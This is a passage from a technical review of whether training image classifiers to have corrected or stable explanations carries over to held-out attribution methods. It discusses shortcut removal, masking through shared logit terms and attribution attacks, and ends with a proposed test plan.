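Networks trained without squares reached 98.8% on digits and 89.1% on clothing, so RRR recovered all the lost accuracy. RRR also lowered the scores from both held-out explainers, though not to zero. On digits, LIME still marked 32% of the square.

Friedrich and colleagues interpret the difference between the zeros and the remaining scores as overfitting to the trained explainer, and conclude that correction works reliably only for that explainer. The CE results suggest a weaker conclusion. CE recovered nearly all the accuracy without training any explainer, so its scores are roughly what each explainer gives to a square that the network ignores. After RRR, all four Grad-CAM and LIME scores are at or below CE's, so by that standard there is nothing left to correct.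 Only the further drop from about 8% to zero is specific to the trained explainer. A network trained without squares and then explained on images with squares would be a cleaner baseline than CE, which keeps the original images in its training data.

The leftover scores have two ordinary causes. The measure counts a pixel just above the threshold as much as the brightest pixel in the image, and Grad-CAM is coarse on this small network. If each pooling layer halves the grid, the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 cells, and each responds to an area 14 pixels wide. The score for a 4-pixel square can therefore come partly from the nearby digit.

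Test accuracy also has to be compared with a baseline. RRR-G's low test accuracy on clothing, 78.6%, seems to come mostly from a poor fit rather than from continued use of the square. Its training accuracy was also low, at 90.2%, so the gap between the two was 12 points, compared with 10 for networks that never saw a square and 41 for ordinary training on the squares. The test accuracies may also be slightly too high, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its test accuracy.

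### Whether the mask matters

A penalty can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the explanation it corrects. To check this, Friedrich and colleagues moved the mask to a small area that contained neither the square nor the digit. RRR's gain in accuracy on digits fell from 19.9 points to 3.3, so most of that gain depended on penalising the right place. CDEP still gained 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 with the correct mask, so although it changed the network, there is little reason to credit the gain to the corrected explanation.

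Another test used masks that covered only half of each square. A network that merely avoided the penalty could have used the shade of the other half. With RRR, the gain on digits was still 19.6 points. On clothing it was 24.2 points instead of 31.1, so some reliance on the uncovered half probably remained. RRR-G's gain on digits fell from 18.5 points to 9.5. A stability penalty likewise covers only part of the space that explainers use, and these results suggest that its effect outside that part could differ considerably between losses.

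### Four combinations

A held-out explainer can look clean or unclean, and the network may or may not still use the shortcut. All four combinations occur, although the evidence for one of them is weaker:

| Held-out explainer | Shortcut no longer used | Shortcut still used |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | RRR on digits | LIME on flower and cancer data; possibly RRR-G on skin lesions |
| Unclean | HINT on digits | HINT on clothing |

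RRR on digits is the case one hopes for, with full accuracy and held-out scores no higher than CE's.

HINT's results on digits show that a held-out explainer can make a successful correction look like a failure. Test accuracy reached 96.6%, only a point below training accuracy, so the network can hardly have depended on the squares. Yet LIME still marked 54% of the square, close to the 60% for ordinary training. Even Grad-CAM, the explainer that HINT trains, marked more of the square than before.

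HINT failed on clothing, where accuracy stayed at 58%. Grad-CAM's score fell from 34.8% to 27.8%, but the input gradient marked slightly more of the square than before, and LIME still marked half of it. This is the closest result to masking in the table. It is a weak example, however, because the weight on HINT's loss was 0.1 for clothing, compared with 1,000 for digits, and may have been too small to change much.

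An explanation that shows no shortcut is most dangerous when the network still uses one. Ross and colleagues found such a case in a dataset that joined 4 measurements of iris flowers to 30 measurements from breast cancer cases. Their network relied on the flower measurements, since its accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when these were removed from the test data. LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer data. The network had been trained without a penalty on its explanations, so a penalty did not cause LIME to miss the shortcut. The input gradient did highlight the flower measurements, and training with a penalty on them made the network about equally accurate with and without them.

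In the skin-lesion experiment, the network may still have used an irrelevant feature after correction, even though its attribution scores fell under all three methods. The feature was a coloured patch that appears in some photographs of benign lesions and has no bearing on the diagnosis. RRR-G lowered Grad-CAM's score for the patches from 35% to 1%. The scores from the methods not used in training also fell, from 33% to 12% for the input gradient and from 64% to 35% for LIME. But the network was still 3.9 points more accurate when the benign test images contained patches, down from 4.6 before correction. Friedrich and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the networks still partly use the patches. Alternatively, the benign images with patches might be easier to classify for some other reason. Testing the same photographs with the patches painted out would settle the matter.

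Training can also make several explanation methods misleading at once, so agreement among them does not prove that the network has stopped using a shortcut.

Even the accuracy test covers only the shortcut that researchers have thought to remove, so a network can pass it by switching to another. For this reason, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes detection as a prerequisite for many correction methods. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches, they noticed from Grad-CAM maps of the corrected network that the dark corners of some photographs might be a second shortcut.

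### Correction on photographs

Recovery is less complete on larger images. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, reward a network for placing its positive attribution scores inside a box around the object. In one experiment, the training photographs showed waterbirds only on water and land birds only on land. With ordinary training, the network recognised 43.4% of waterbirds on land. Rewarding the share of attribution inside the box raised this to 56.1%, although only 1% of the training images had boxes.

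They then reversed the task, training the network to classify the background and rewarding attribution outside the box. Accuracy on the hardest group rose again, from 56.6% to 62.8%. The same images and boxes could therefore be used to steer the network towards either the bird or the background, which is good evidence that the loss changed what the network used. But in the original task the network still recognised only 56% of waterbirds on land, so it still relied heavily on the background.

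Rao and colleagues evaluate each network with the same kind of explainer that guided its training, so they don't test whether the improvement transfers to other kinds. The closest result shows transfer between layers for a single explainer. In B-cos networks, whose design provides an explanation at every layer, training the explanation at a middle layer improved the explanation at the input about as much as training at the input did.

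Their comparison at the last convolutional layer shows why a different name does not make an explainer held-out. In the networks discussed earlier whose Grad-CAM weights are constants, $w_k/Z$, multiplying each cell of the last feature maps by its derivative and adding over the maps gives

$$\sum_k\frac{w_k}{Z}A^k_{ij}$$

which is exactly the Grad-CAM map before its ReLU. Training on one of these and testing on the other would find almost perfect transfer, whatever the network had learned.

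### Where scores fall and how much they move

These results apply to stability training only by analogy, because correction concerns which features get high attribution scores, while stability concerns how much the scores change. Let $s$ be the shade of the grey square, which is the shortcut, and $x$ a feature of the digit. The function $f=s$ relies entirely on the shortcut, but its input gradient is constant. The rippled line from earlier, $g=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$, ignores the shortcut, but its gradient is unstable. Correction would reject $f$ and accept $g$, and stability training would do the reverse. We therefore can't infer anything about a network's curvature from its recovered accuracy on Decoy MNIST.

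The analogy supports a modest expectation that penalising one explainer can change the function, even when the loss allows masking. A staircase function could have satisfied the gradient penalty while keeping the shortcut, but the trained networks did not learn one.

However, a network that stops using the grey square can still classify the digit, so it loses little accuracy from the correction. Removing fine irregularities from the whole function may reduce accuracy much more, which would create a stronger incentive to hide them from the explainer used in the loss.

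### Consistency under mirrored images

In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to stability training, since they train explanations to move with the image when it is mirrored. Their trained explainer, LIMA, is removal-based. It divides a photograph into regions and repeatedly reveals the one that best supports the prediction, until the revealed regions alone score high enough. The loss penalises the network unless the matching regions of the mirrored image rank first, in the same order.

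On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the share of LIMA's explanation that falls inside the box around the object rose from 0.55 to 0.68. The share for Grad-ECLIP, a held-out gradient-based explainer, rose only from 0.74 to 0.75. On the larger ViT-L/16, the gains were 0.11 for LIMA and 0.06 for Grad-ECLIP. Jiao and colleagues call the transfer partial. These figures again measure where scores fall, and Jiao and colleagues did not run a test with a known shortcut.

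Stability was measured only with LIMA, as the overlap between the regions it selects before and after the image is mirrored. The score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on ViT-B/16, but it includes a penalty that multiplies the overlap when the two regions together cover more than two thirds of the image. Training shrank the average region from 55% of the image to 31%. Two regions of these sizes that overlapped only by chance would score about 0.08 before training and 0.18 after, so much of the reported gain could come from smaller regions. Accuracy on transformed photographs is a more independent check, and it improved by an average of 0.55 points on a ResNet-50.

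The comparison networks in Jiao and colleagues' paper test the opposite direction, whether training on gradient-based maps stabilises a removal-based explainer. Jiao and colleagues trained them with GC and CGC, two earlier methods for making maps consistent, and used Grad-ECLIP maps for both. On ViT-B/16, LIMA's stability was 0.14 with GC and 0.13 with CGC, against 0.14 with neither. ViT-L/16 showed no gain either. Direct comparisons like this are rare and would be useful to an analyst who uses LIME or SHAP, and this one found no transfer. But mirroring moves an image much further than an attribution attack does. The paper also gives no stability scores for Grad-ECLIP itself, so GC and CGC may have produced little stability to transfer.

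## Tests that separate a smoother function from masking

The shortcut test is convincing because accuracy does not depend on any explainer. Stability training has no such ready-made check. A network can do well on a stability test without having a smoother function because its scores have shrunk, because the output that the explainer uses contains a part that does not affect the prediction, or because the attack failed. Researchers can check for each of these separately.

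### Smaller gradients

Many stability penalties limit the absolute change in the gradient, $\|\nabla f(x+d)-\nabla f(x)\|$. Multiplying a network's class scores by 0.1 cuts this change to a tenth, but the heat map looks just as unstable, because plotting software rescales every map to the same range. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* that penalties on the absolute change or the Hessian are insufficient for this reason.

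A function with two features shows the problem:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+x_2+10x_1^2+10x_2^2$$

Moving the input from $(0,0)$ to $(-0.1,0.1)$ leaves the output at 0 but changes the gradient from $(3,1)$ to $(1,3)$, so the two features swap ranks. The table compares $f$ with a scaled-down copy and with a function that really is smoother, $g=3x_1+x_2+x_1^2+x_2^2$:

| Function | Gradient before | Gradient after | Curvature | Absolute change | Cosine distance |
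|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | 20 | 2.83 | 0.40 |
| $0.1f$ | (0.3, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 2 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| $g$ | (3, 1) | (2.8, 1.2) | 2 | 0.28 | 0.003 |

Only $g$ has a stable explanation, but $0.1f$ and $g$ have the same absolute change and the same curvature. Cosine distance distinguishes them, and so does curvature divided by the length of the gradient at the starting point. This ratio is 6.3 for both $f$ and $0.1f$ but 0.63 for $g$. Joo and colleagues prove that, for small changes, a ratio of this kind bounds the cosine distance.

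The classification loss limits how far a network can shrink its scores. If two classes' scores differ by 10, the network gives the higher one a probability above 99.99%. Dividing the scores by ten lowers that to 73%, which raises the loss. A strong penalty can still outweigh that increase. In one of Joo and colleagues' small examples, a regulariser that discourages confident predictions reduced the absolute distance between two nearby gradients but left them pointing in very different directions.

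Their remedy penalises both the absolute change and the cosine distance between the gradients at an image and at a randomly altered copy. They keep the absolute term because cosine distance alone doesn't penalise a gradient that keeps its direction inside the training region but shrinks towards the edge. For example, $x-x^3/3$ has slope $1-x^2$, which is positive between −1 and 1, so a cosine penalty covering that range would be zero even though the slope changes sign just outside it. Stability tests should therefore include changes somewhat larger than those used in training.

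Wang and Kong's related loss for integrated gradients, IGR, penalises the cosine distance between two maps. It also trains the network to predict correctly on altered images, so any gain may come partly from ordinary adversarial training.

Joo and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-18 networks with softplus activations. One of the explainers was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels. It is a held-out explainer here because the penalties use only the input gradient. The table gives the average cosine similarity between maps before and after random changes to the image:

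| Data and explainer | Ordinary | Hessian penalty | Absolute change | Absolute change and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, input gradient | 0.724 | 0.864 | 0.908 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-10, LRP | 0.972 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet-100, input gradient | 0.790 | 0.830 | 0.913 | 0.942 |
| ImageNet-100, LRP | 0.948 | 0.947 | 0.970 | 0.976 |

Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of ordinary training. The penalty on absolute change did more than shrink the gradients, because shrinking them could not have raised the cosine similarity. Adding the cosine term gave a further, smaller gain. LRP had little room to improve, partly because this version gives no negative scores, and maps without negative scores can have a high cosine similarity even if they look fairly different.

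In a second test, Joo and colleagues restored an image's pixels in order of their scores in an attacked map and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way. On the ordinary ImageNet-100 network, using the attacked LRP map instead of the original lowered this average by 14.8 percentage points. On the network trained with both penalties, the drop was 7.6 points. For the input gradient, the drop shrank only from 10.0 to 8.2 points, despite the large gain under random changes. The test uses only the order of the scores, not their size, so the LRP result is good evidence that the gain for a held-out explainer was not due to scale. However, the drops also depend on how each network responds to partly blank images.

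A useless map can score well even on a scale-free measure. When Joo and colleagues gave the cosine term too much weight, some networks produced maps that highlighted edges whatever the image contained. These maps were very stable, but restoring pixels in the order the maps ranked them gave low probabilities. In *EvalAttAI*, Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) also note that a map's consistency does not show how much its highlighted pixels matter to the model. They found that robust networks' explanations looked more plausible but were not generally more faithful. One simple check is to compare the maps of unrelated photographs. If these are nearly as similar to each other as the maps of a single photograph before and after an attack, the stability means little.

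### Which output the explainer uses

A classifier first computes a score $z_i$ for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. Many explainers use the logit of the predicted class. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $s(x)$ to every logit changes the logits' gradients but none of the probabilities:

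$$\log p_i=z_i-\log\sum_je^{z_j}$$

$$(z_i+s)-\log\sum_je^{z_j+s}=z_i+s-s-\log\sum_je^{z_j}=\log p_i$$

Adding the same function $s$ to every logit changes the gradient of logit $i$ to $\nabla z_i+\nabla s$, which can be almost anything. The gradient of the log-probability, $\nabla z_i-\sum_jp_j\nabla z_j$, stays the same because the probabilities sum to 1, so the $\nabla s$ terms cancel.

This allows a thorough form of masking. Let $w$ be any fixed vector and choose $s(x)=w\cdot x-\max_jz_j(x)$. The highest logit is then $w\cdot x$ for every image, so the input gradient of the predicted class is always $w$. The gradient map is perfectly stable, but the network's predictions and confidence are unchanged. Testing a held-out explainer might not reveal this, because integrated gradients of the same logit would also look stable wherever the predicted class stays the same along the path.

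Lerma and Lucas (2023) built a simpler example from a trained VGG19 network in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They summed the activations in the top-left cell of the last layer of feature maps, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the object was a football, a maze or a dog, but maps computed from the probabilities didn't change.

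Lerma and Lucas also show that the classification loss has zero derivative with respect to the shared term, so ordinary training puts no pressure on it. The effect of a stability penalty depends on which output it uses. ART and the penalties of Joo and colleagues use logit gradients, so training could lower these penalties by changing the shared term. IG-NORM and SSR use the training loss, which the shared term does not affect. They could make the probabilities smoother while leaving the logits irregular. An analyst who explained the logits would then wrongly conclude that stability had not transferred.

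Training does not necessarily use this freedom. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a CIFAR-100 network to have more curved logits, and its accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 74.9%. They then generated images from this network and an ordinary one by raising the logits of chosen classes. A separate classifier recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network but only 16% from the more curved one. Training can therefore change the logits' geometry a great deal with little loss of accuracy, although the probabilities probably changed too.

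Log-probabilities avoid the shared term but have a weakness of their own. With two classes,

$$\nabla\log p_1=(1-p_1)(\nabla z_1-\nabla z_2)$$

At 99% confidence, this gradient is a hundredth as long as the difference between the logit gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can dominate gradients this small. With more than two classes, the gradient's direction can also change when the small remaining probability moves between the other classes. The margin $m=z_a-z_b$ is a better output to test, where $a$ is the predicted class and $b$ the runner-up on the original image. The shared term cancels, and the margin's gradient does not automatically shrink as confidence rises.

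Tests should also use the same output for every explainer and network. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the performance of gradient-based explainers varies considerably between logits and probabilities.

### Attacks that fail for lack of a signal

An attack on the input gradient needs second derivatives to find its direction. A ReLU network's are zero almost everywhere, so testers compute the direction on a copy with softplus in place of ReLU, as Wang and colleagues describe. Without the copy, an attack on $\min(x_1,x_2)$ that starts at $(1,1.01)$ would never move, although the gradient flips by $(1.01,1)$. The second derivative of softplus is

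$$S''_\beta(z)=\beta\,\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-t})$. In the example, the input to the ReLU is $z=x_1-x_2=-0.01$. With $\beta=100$, the second derivative is about 20, and the attack correctly raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$. With $\beta=10{,}000$, it is below $10^{-39}$, because the copy is almost identical to the ReLU network and bends only at the kink itself. With $\beta=0.01$, it is 0.0025, and the copy is so close to linear that it is a poor guide to the original network. The best $\beta$ depends on how far away the kinks are, and training may change that distance. The softplus copy should serve only to find the altered image. The maps before and after must come from the original network, because the copy's own explanations are smoother.

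An attack may be too weak if it does less damage with more steps or a larger limit, does not clearly succeed on the ordinary network, or does no more damage than random changes of the same size. Any altered image within the limit that keeps the prediction is a valid attack, so a tester can also try random changes and changes found by attacking other explainers, then record the most damaging result for each image.

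### What transferred attacks can add

Input changes found by attacking one explainer are useful when searching for changes that disturb another, but they are hard to interpret when they do little damage. In Wang and colleagues' transferred-attack experiment on an ordinary ResNet-50, changes aimed at the input gradient disturbed integrated gradients more than they disturbed SmoothGrad or Uniform Gradient, which averages gradients over uniform instead of Gaussian noise.

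Direct attacks on an ordinary ImageNet network ranked the methods in the same order, with the smoothed explainers steadier than integrated gradients. Under the same kind of attack, the cosine distance averaged over several attack sizes was about 0.25 for integrated gradients, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for Uniform Gradient. Neither result shows whether stability-trained networks resist transferred attacks.

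Testing whether stability training also protects integrated gradients requires running the same attack on an ordinary network and a stability-trained one. But the attack may change integrated gradients less on the trained network only because it changed the input gradient less. Suppose it turns the input gradient by 60 degrees on the ordinary network and by 20 degrees on the trained one. It would be fairer to enlarge the attack on the trained network until it also turns the input gradient by 60 degrees, then compare the changes in integrated gradients. This would show whether changes to the input gradient carry over less to integrated gradients in the trained network. Measuring how stable integrated gradients is would still require attacking it directly.

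### Measures that punish small shifts

Suppose an explanation highlights scattered single pixels, and an attack moves each highlight one pixel to the right. The top-$k$ intersection falls to zero, although a person would see the same map. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that under such measures, random changes could look as damaging as established attacks.

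Their alternative counts a top pixel as preserved if it lies within $w$ pixels of a top pixel in the other map. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, attacks on integrated gradients left a top-$k$ intersection of about 40%. But more than 90% of the top pixels after the attack lay within one pixel of an original top pixel, so most of the apparent damage was local.

The choice between the two measures also affects conclusions about training. Kamath and colleagues applied random changes to photographs and compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. They included DeepLIFT, an explainer that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Each cell gives the ordinary network's score and then the adversarially trained network's:

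| Explainer | Top-$k$ intersection | Share within three pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.38 → 0.17 | 0.79 → 0.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.71 → 0.73 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 → 0.56 | 0.76 → 0.97 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training made integrated gradients less stable when measured by exact overlap, but made almost no difference when the measure allowed three pixels of tolerance. Kamath and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes explanations more stable on small datasets but that the advantage disappears on larger ones. However, the ImageNet scores come from random changes, so direct attacks could give a different result.

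The tolerant measure can be high by chance. If 1,000 top pixels lie at random in a 224-by-224 image, about 62% of the image lies within three pixels of one of them. The chance level for exact overlap is 2%. A score of 0.72 may therefore be only a modest result for a scattered map. Comparing maps from unrelated images would give the right baseline for each network.

High scores on the tolerant measure also came mostly from attacks designed to lower exact overlap. When Kamath and colleagues aimed an attack at the tolerant measure, it lowered both scores less, which suggests that the attack's search worked badly. In their survey, 70% of responses favoured the tolerant measure over top-$k$ intersection, but that figure includes responses saying that the two maps looked different but both seemed related to the image. It is safest to report cosine distance and a tolerant measure together, each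 with its chance level.

### Separating a fragile explainer from a fragile network

Two images that look alike can produce quite different outputs, and their explanations should then be allowed to differ. Kiourti and colleagues therefore count an altered image as similar only if the logit of the predicted class also stays within a set distance of its original value. For each image, they train a generator to produce similar images, then record the average absolute change in the explanation.

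One study compared eight explainers on accurate networks and on networks trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies were 83.9% and 56.9%. Under an existing sensitivity measure, integrated gradients ranked last on the accurate network but fourth on the briefly trained one. Under the study's new measure, the explainers ranked in the same order on both networks.

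A constant ranking of explainers helps in choosing one, but testing transfer requires keeping the explainer fixed and changing the network. The ranking may also be constant simply because the measure uses absolute changes, so explainers that produce small scores rank as stable on any network. The test also allowed the logit to differ by up to 5 units, which can change the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. Even if the logit stays the same, the probability can change if the other logits move.

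A tester can match outputs by recording how much each attack changes the margin and comparing the two networks only on attacks that change it by similar amounts. Otherwise, a network with steadier predictions could appear to have steadier explanations merely because the attacks changed its output less.

### A test plan

The plan starts with pairs of networks that share the same architecture, data and random starting weights, one trained normally and the other with the stability penalty. Several pairs are necessary because stability varies between ordinary networks. The accuracy of the two networks in each pair should match to within about a percentage point, as in Joo and colleagues' comparison. If the penalty lowers accuracy by much more than that, as IG-NORM did, it is useful to also compare the penalised network with an ordinary one stopped early at the same accuracy.

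The next step is to measure curvature without any explainer. For a direction $v$ of length 1 and a small step $h$, three outputs are enough:

$$\kappa(x,v,h)=\frac{|m(x+hv)-2m(x)+m(x-hv)|}{h^2}$$

If $m$ has continuous second derivatives, $\kappa$ can't exceed the largest curvature on the segment, so a high value means that the function bends sharply there. $\kappa$ also detects kinks. For $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the points $(1,1.01)$, $(1.005,1.005)$ and $(1.01,1)$ give $\kappa = 200$, although the second derivatives are zero on both sides of the kink.

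Random directions are a poor choice for photographs. If only one of 150,000 directions is curved, with a curvature of 1,000, a random direction gives about 0.007 on average. Searching for the worst direction works better. The search starts from a random $v$ and repeatedly replaces it with $\nabla m(x+hv)-\nabla m(x)$, rescaled to length 1. It uses gradients, but the final value depends only on outputs. The test needs several step sizes because a long step can miss fine ripples. On the rippled line, a step of 0.001 gives up to 9,200, but a step of 0.05 gives at most 0.3. Dividing $\kappa$ by the length of $\nabla m(x)$ removes the effect of scale. The approximate Hessian in SSR would be a poor substitute because it ignores kinks and SSR already trains the network to make it small.

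The tester should repeat these measurements throughout the attack region and at the inputs where the held-out explainers evaluate the function, which are noisy copies of the image for SmoothGrad and dimmed copies for integrated gradients. For LIME and SHAP, the tester should measure how much $m$ changes between the original and attacked images when the same mask is applied to both.

The tester then needs to attack each held-out explainer separately and directly on both networks, using the same computing budget but tuning the attack settings for each network. The tester compares normalised maps and, for LIME and SHAP, uses the same masks before and after the attack. Finally, the tester checks that the explanations still contain information by restoring pixels in order of their scores or by comparing maps of unrelated images.

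The table lists what different results would support:

| Result, compared with the ordinary network | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The trained explainer is steadier, and there are no other measurements | Neither reading, because both predict it |
| Absolute changes are smaller, but normalised distances are the same | Smaller scores, not greater stability |
| Relative curvature is lower, and direct attacks do less damage to the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | A smoother function at the points measured |
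| The trained explainer is steadier, but relative curvature is the same and direct attacks on the input gradient do as much damage as before | Masking |
| Maps of the logit are steadier, but maps of the margin are not | Masking through a term shared by all logits |
| Relative curvature is lower near the image, but LIME and SHAP are no steadier | A smoother function near the image only; by itself, the LIME and SHAP result fits both readings |
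| SmoothGrad is stable on both networks | Neither reading, because the explainer's own averaging may be the cause |
| Grad-CAM or attention maps are no steadier | Neither reading, because the function alone does not determine these maps |
| Transferred attacks do little damage, but direct attacks do a lot | An unstable held-out explainer, which fits both readings |
| Direct attacks do less damage than random changes | A failed attack, so no conclusion about stability |
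| All maps are steadier, but unrelated images also have similar maps | Uninformative explanations |
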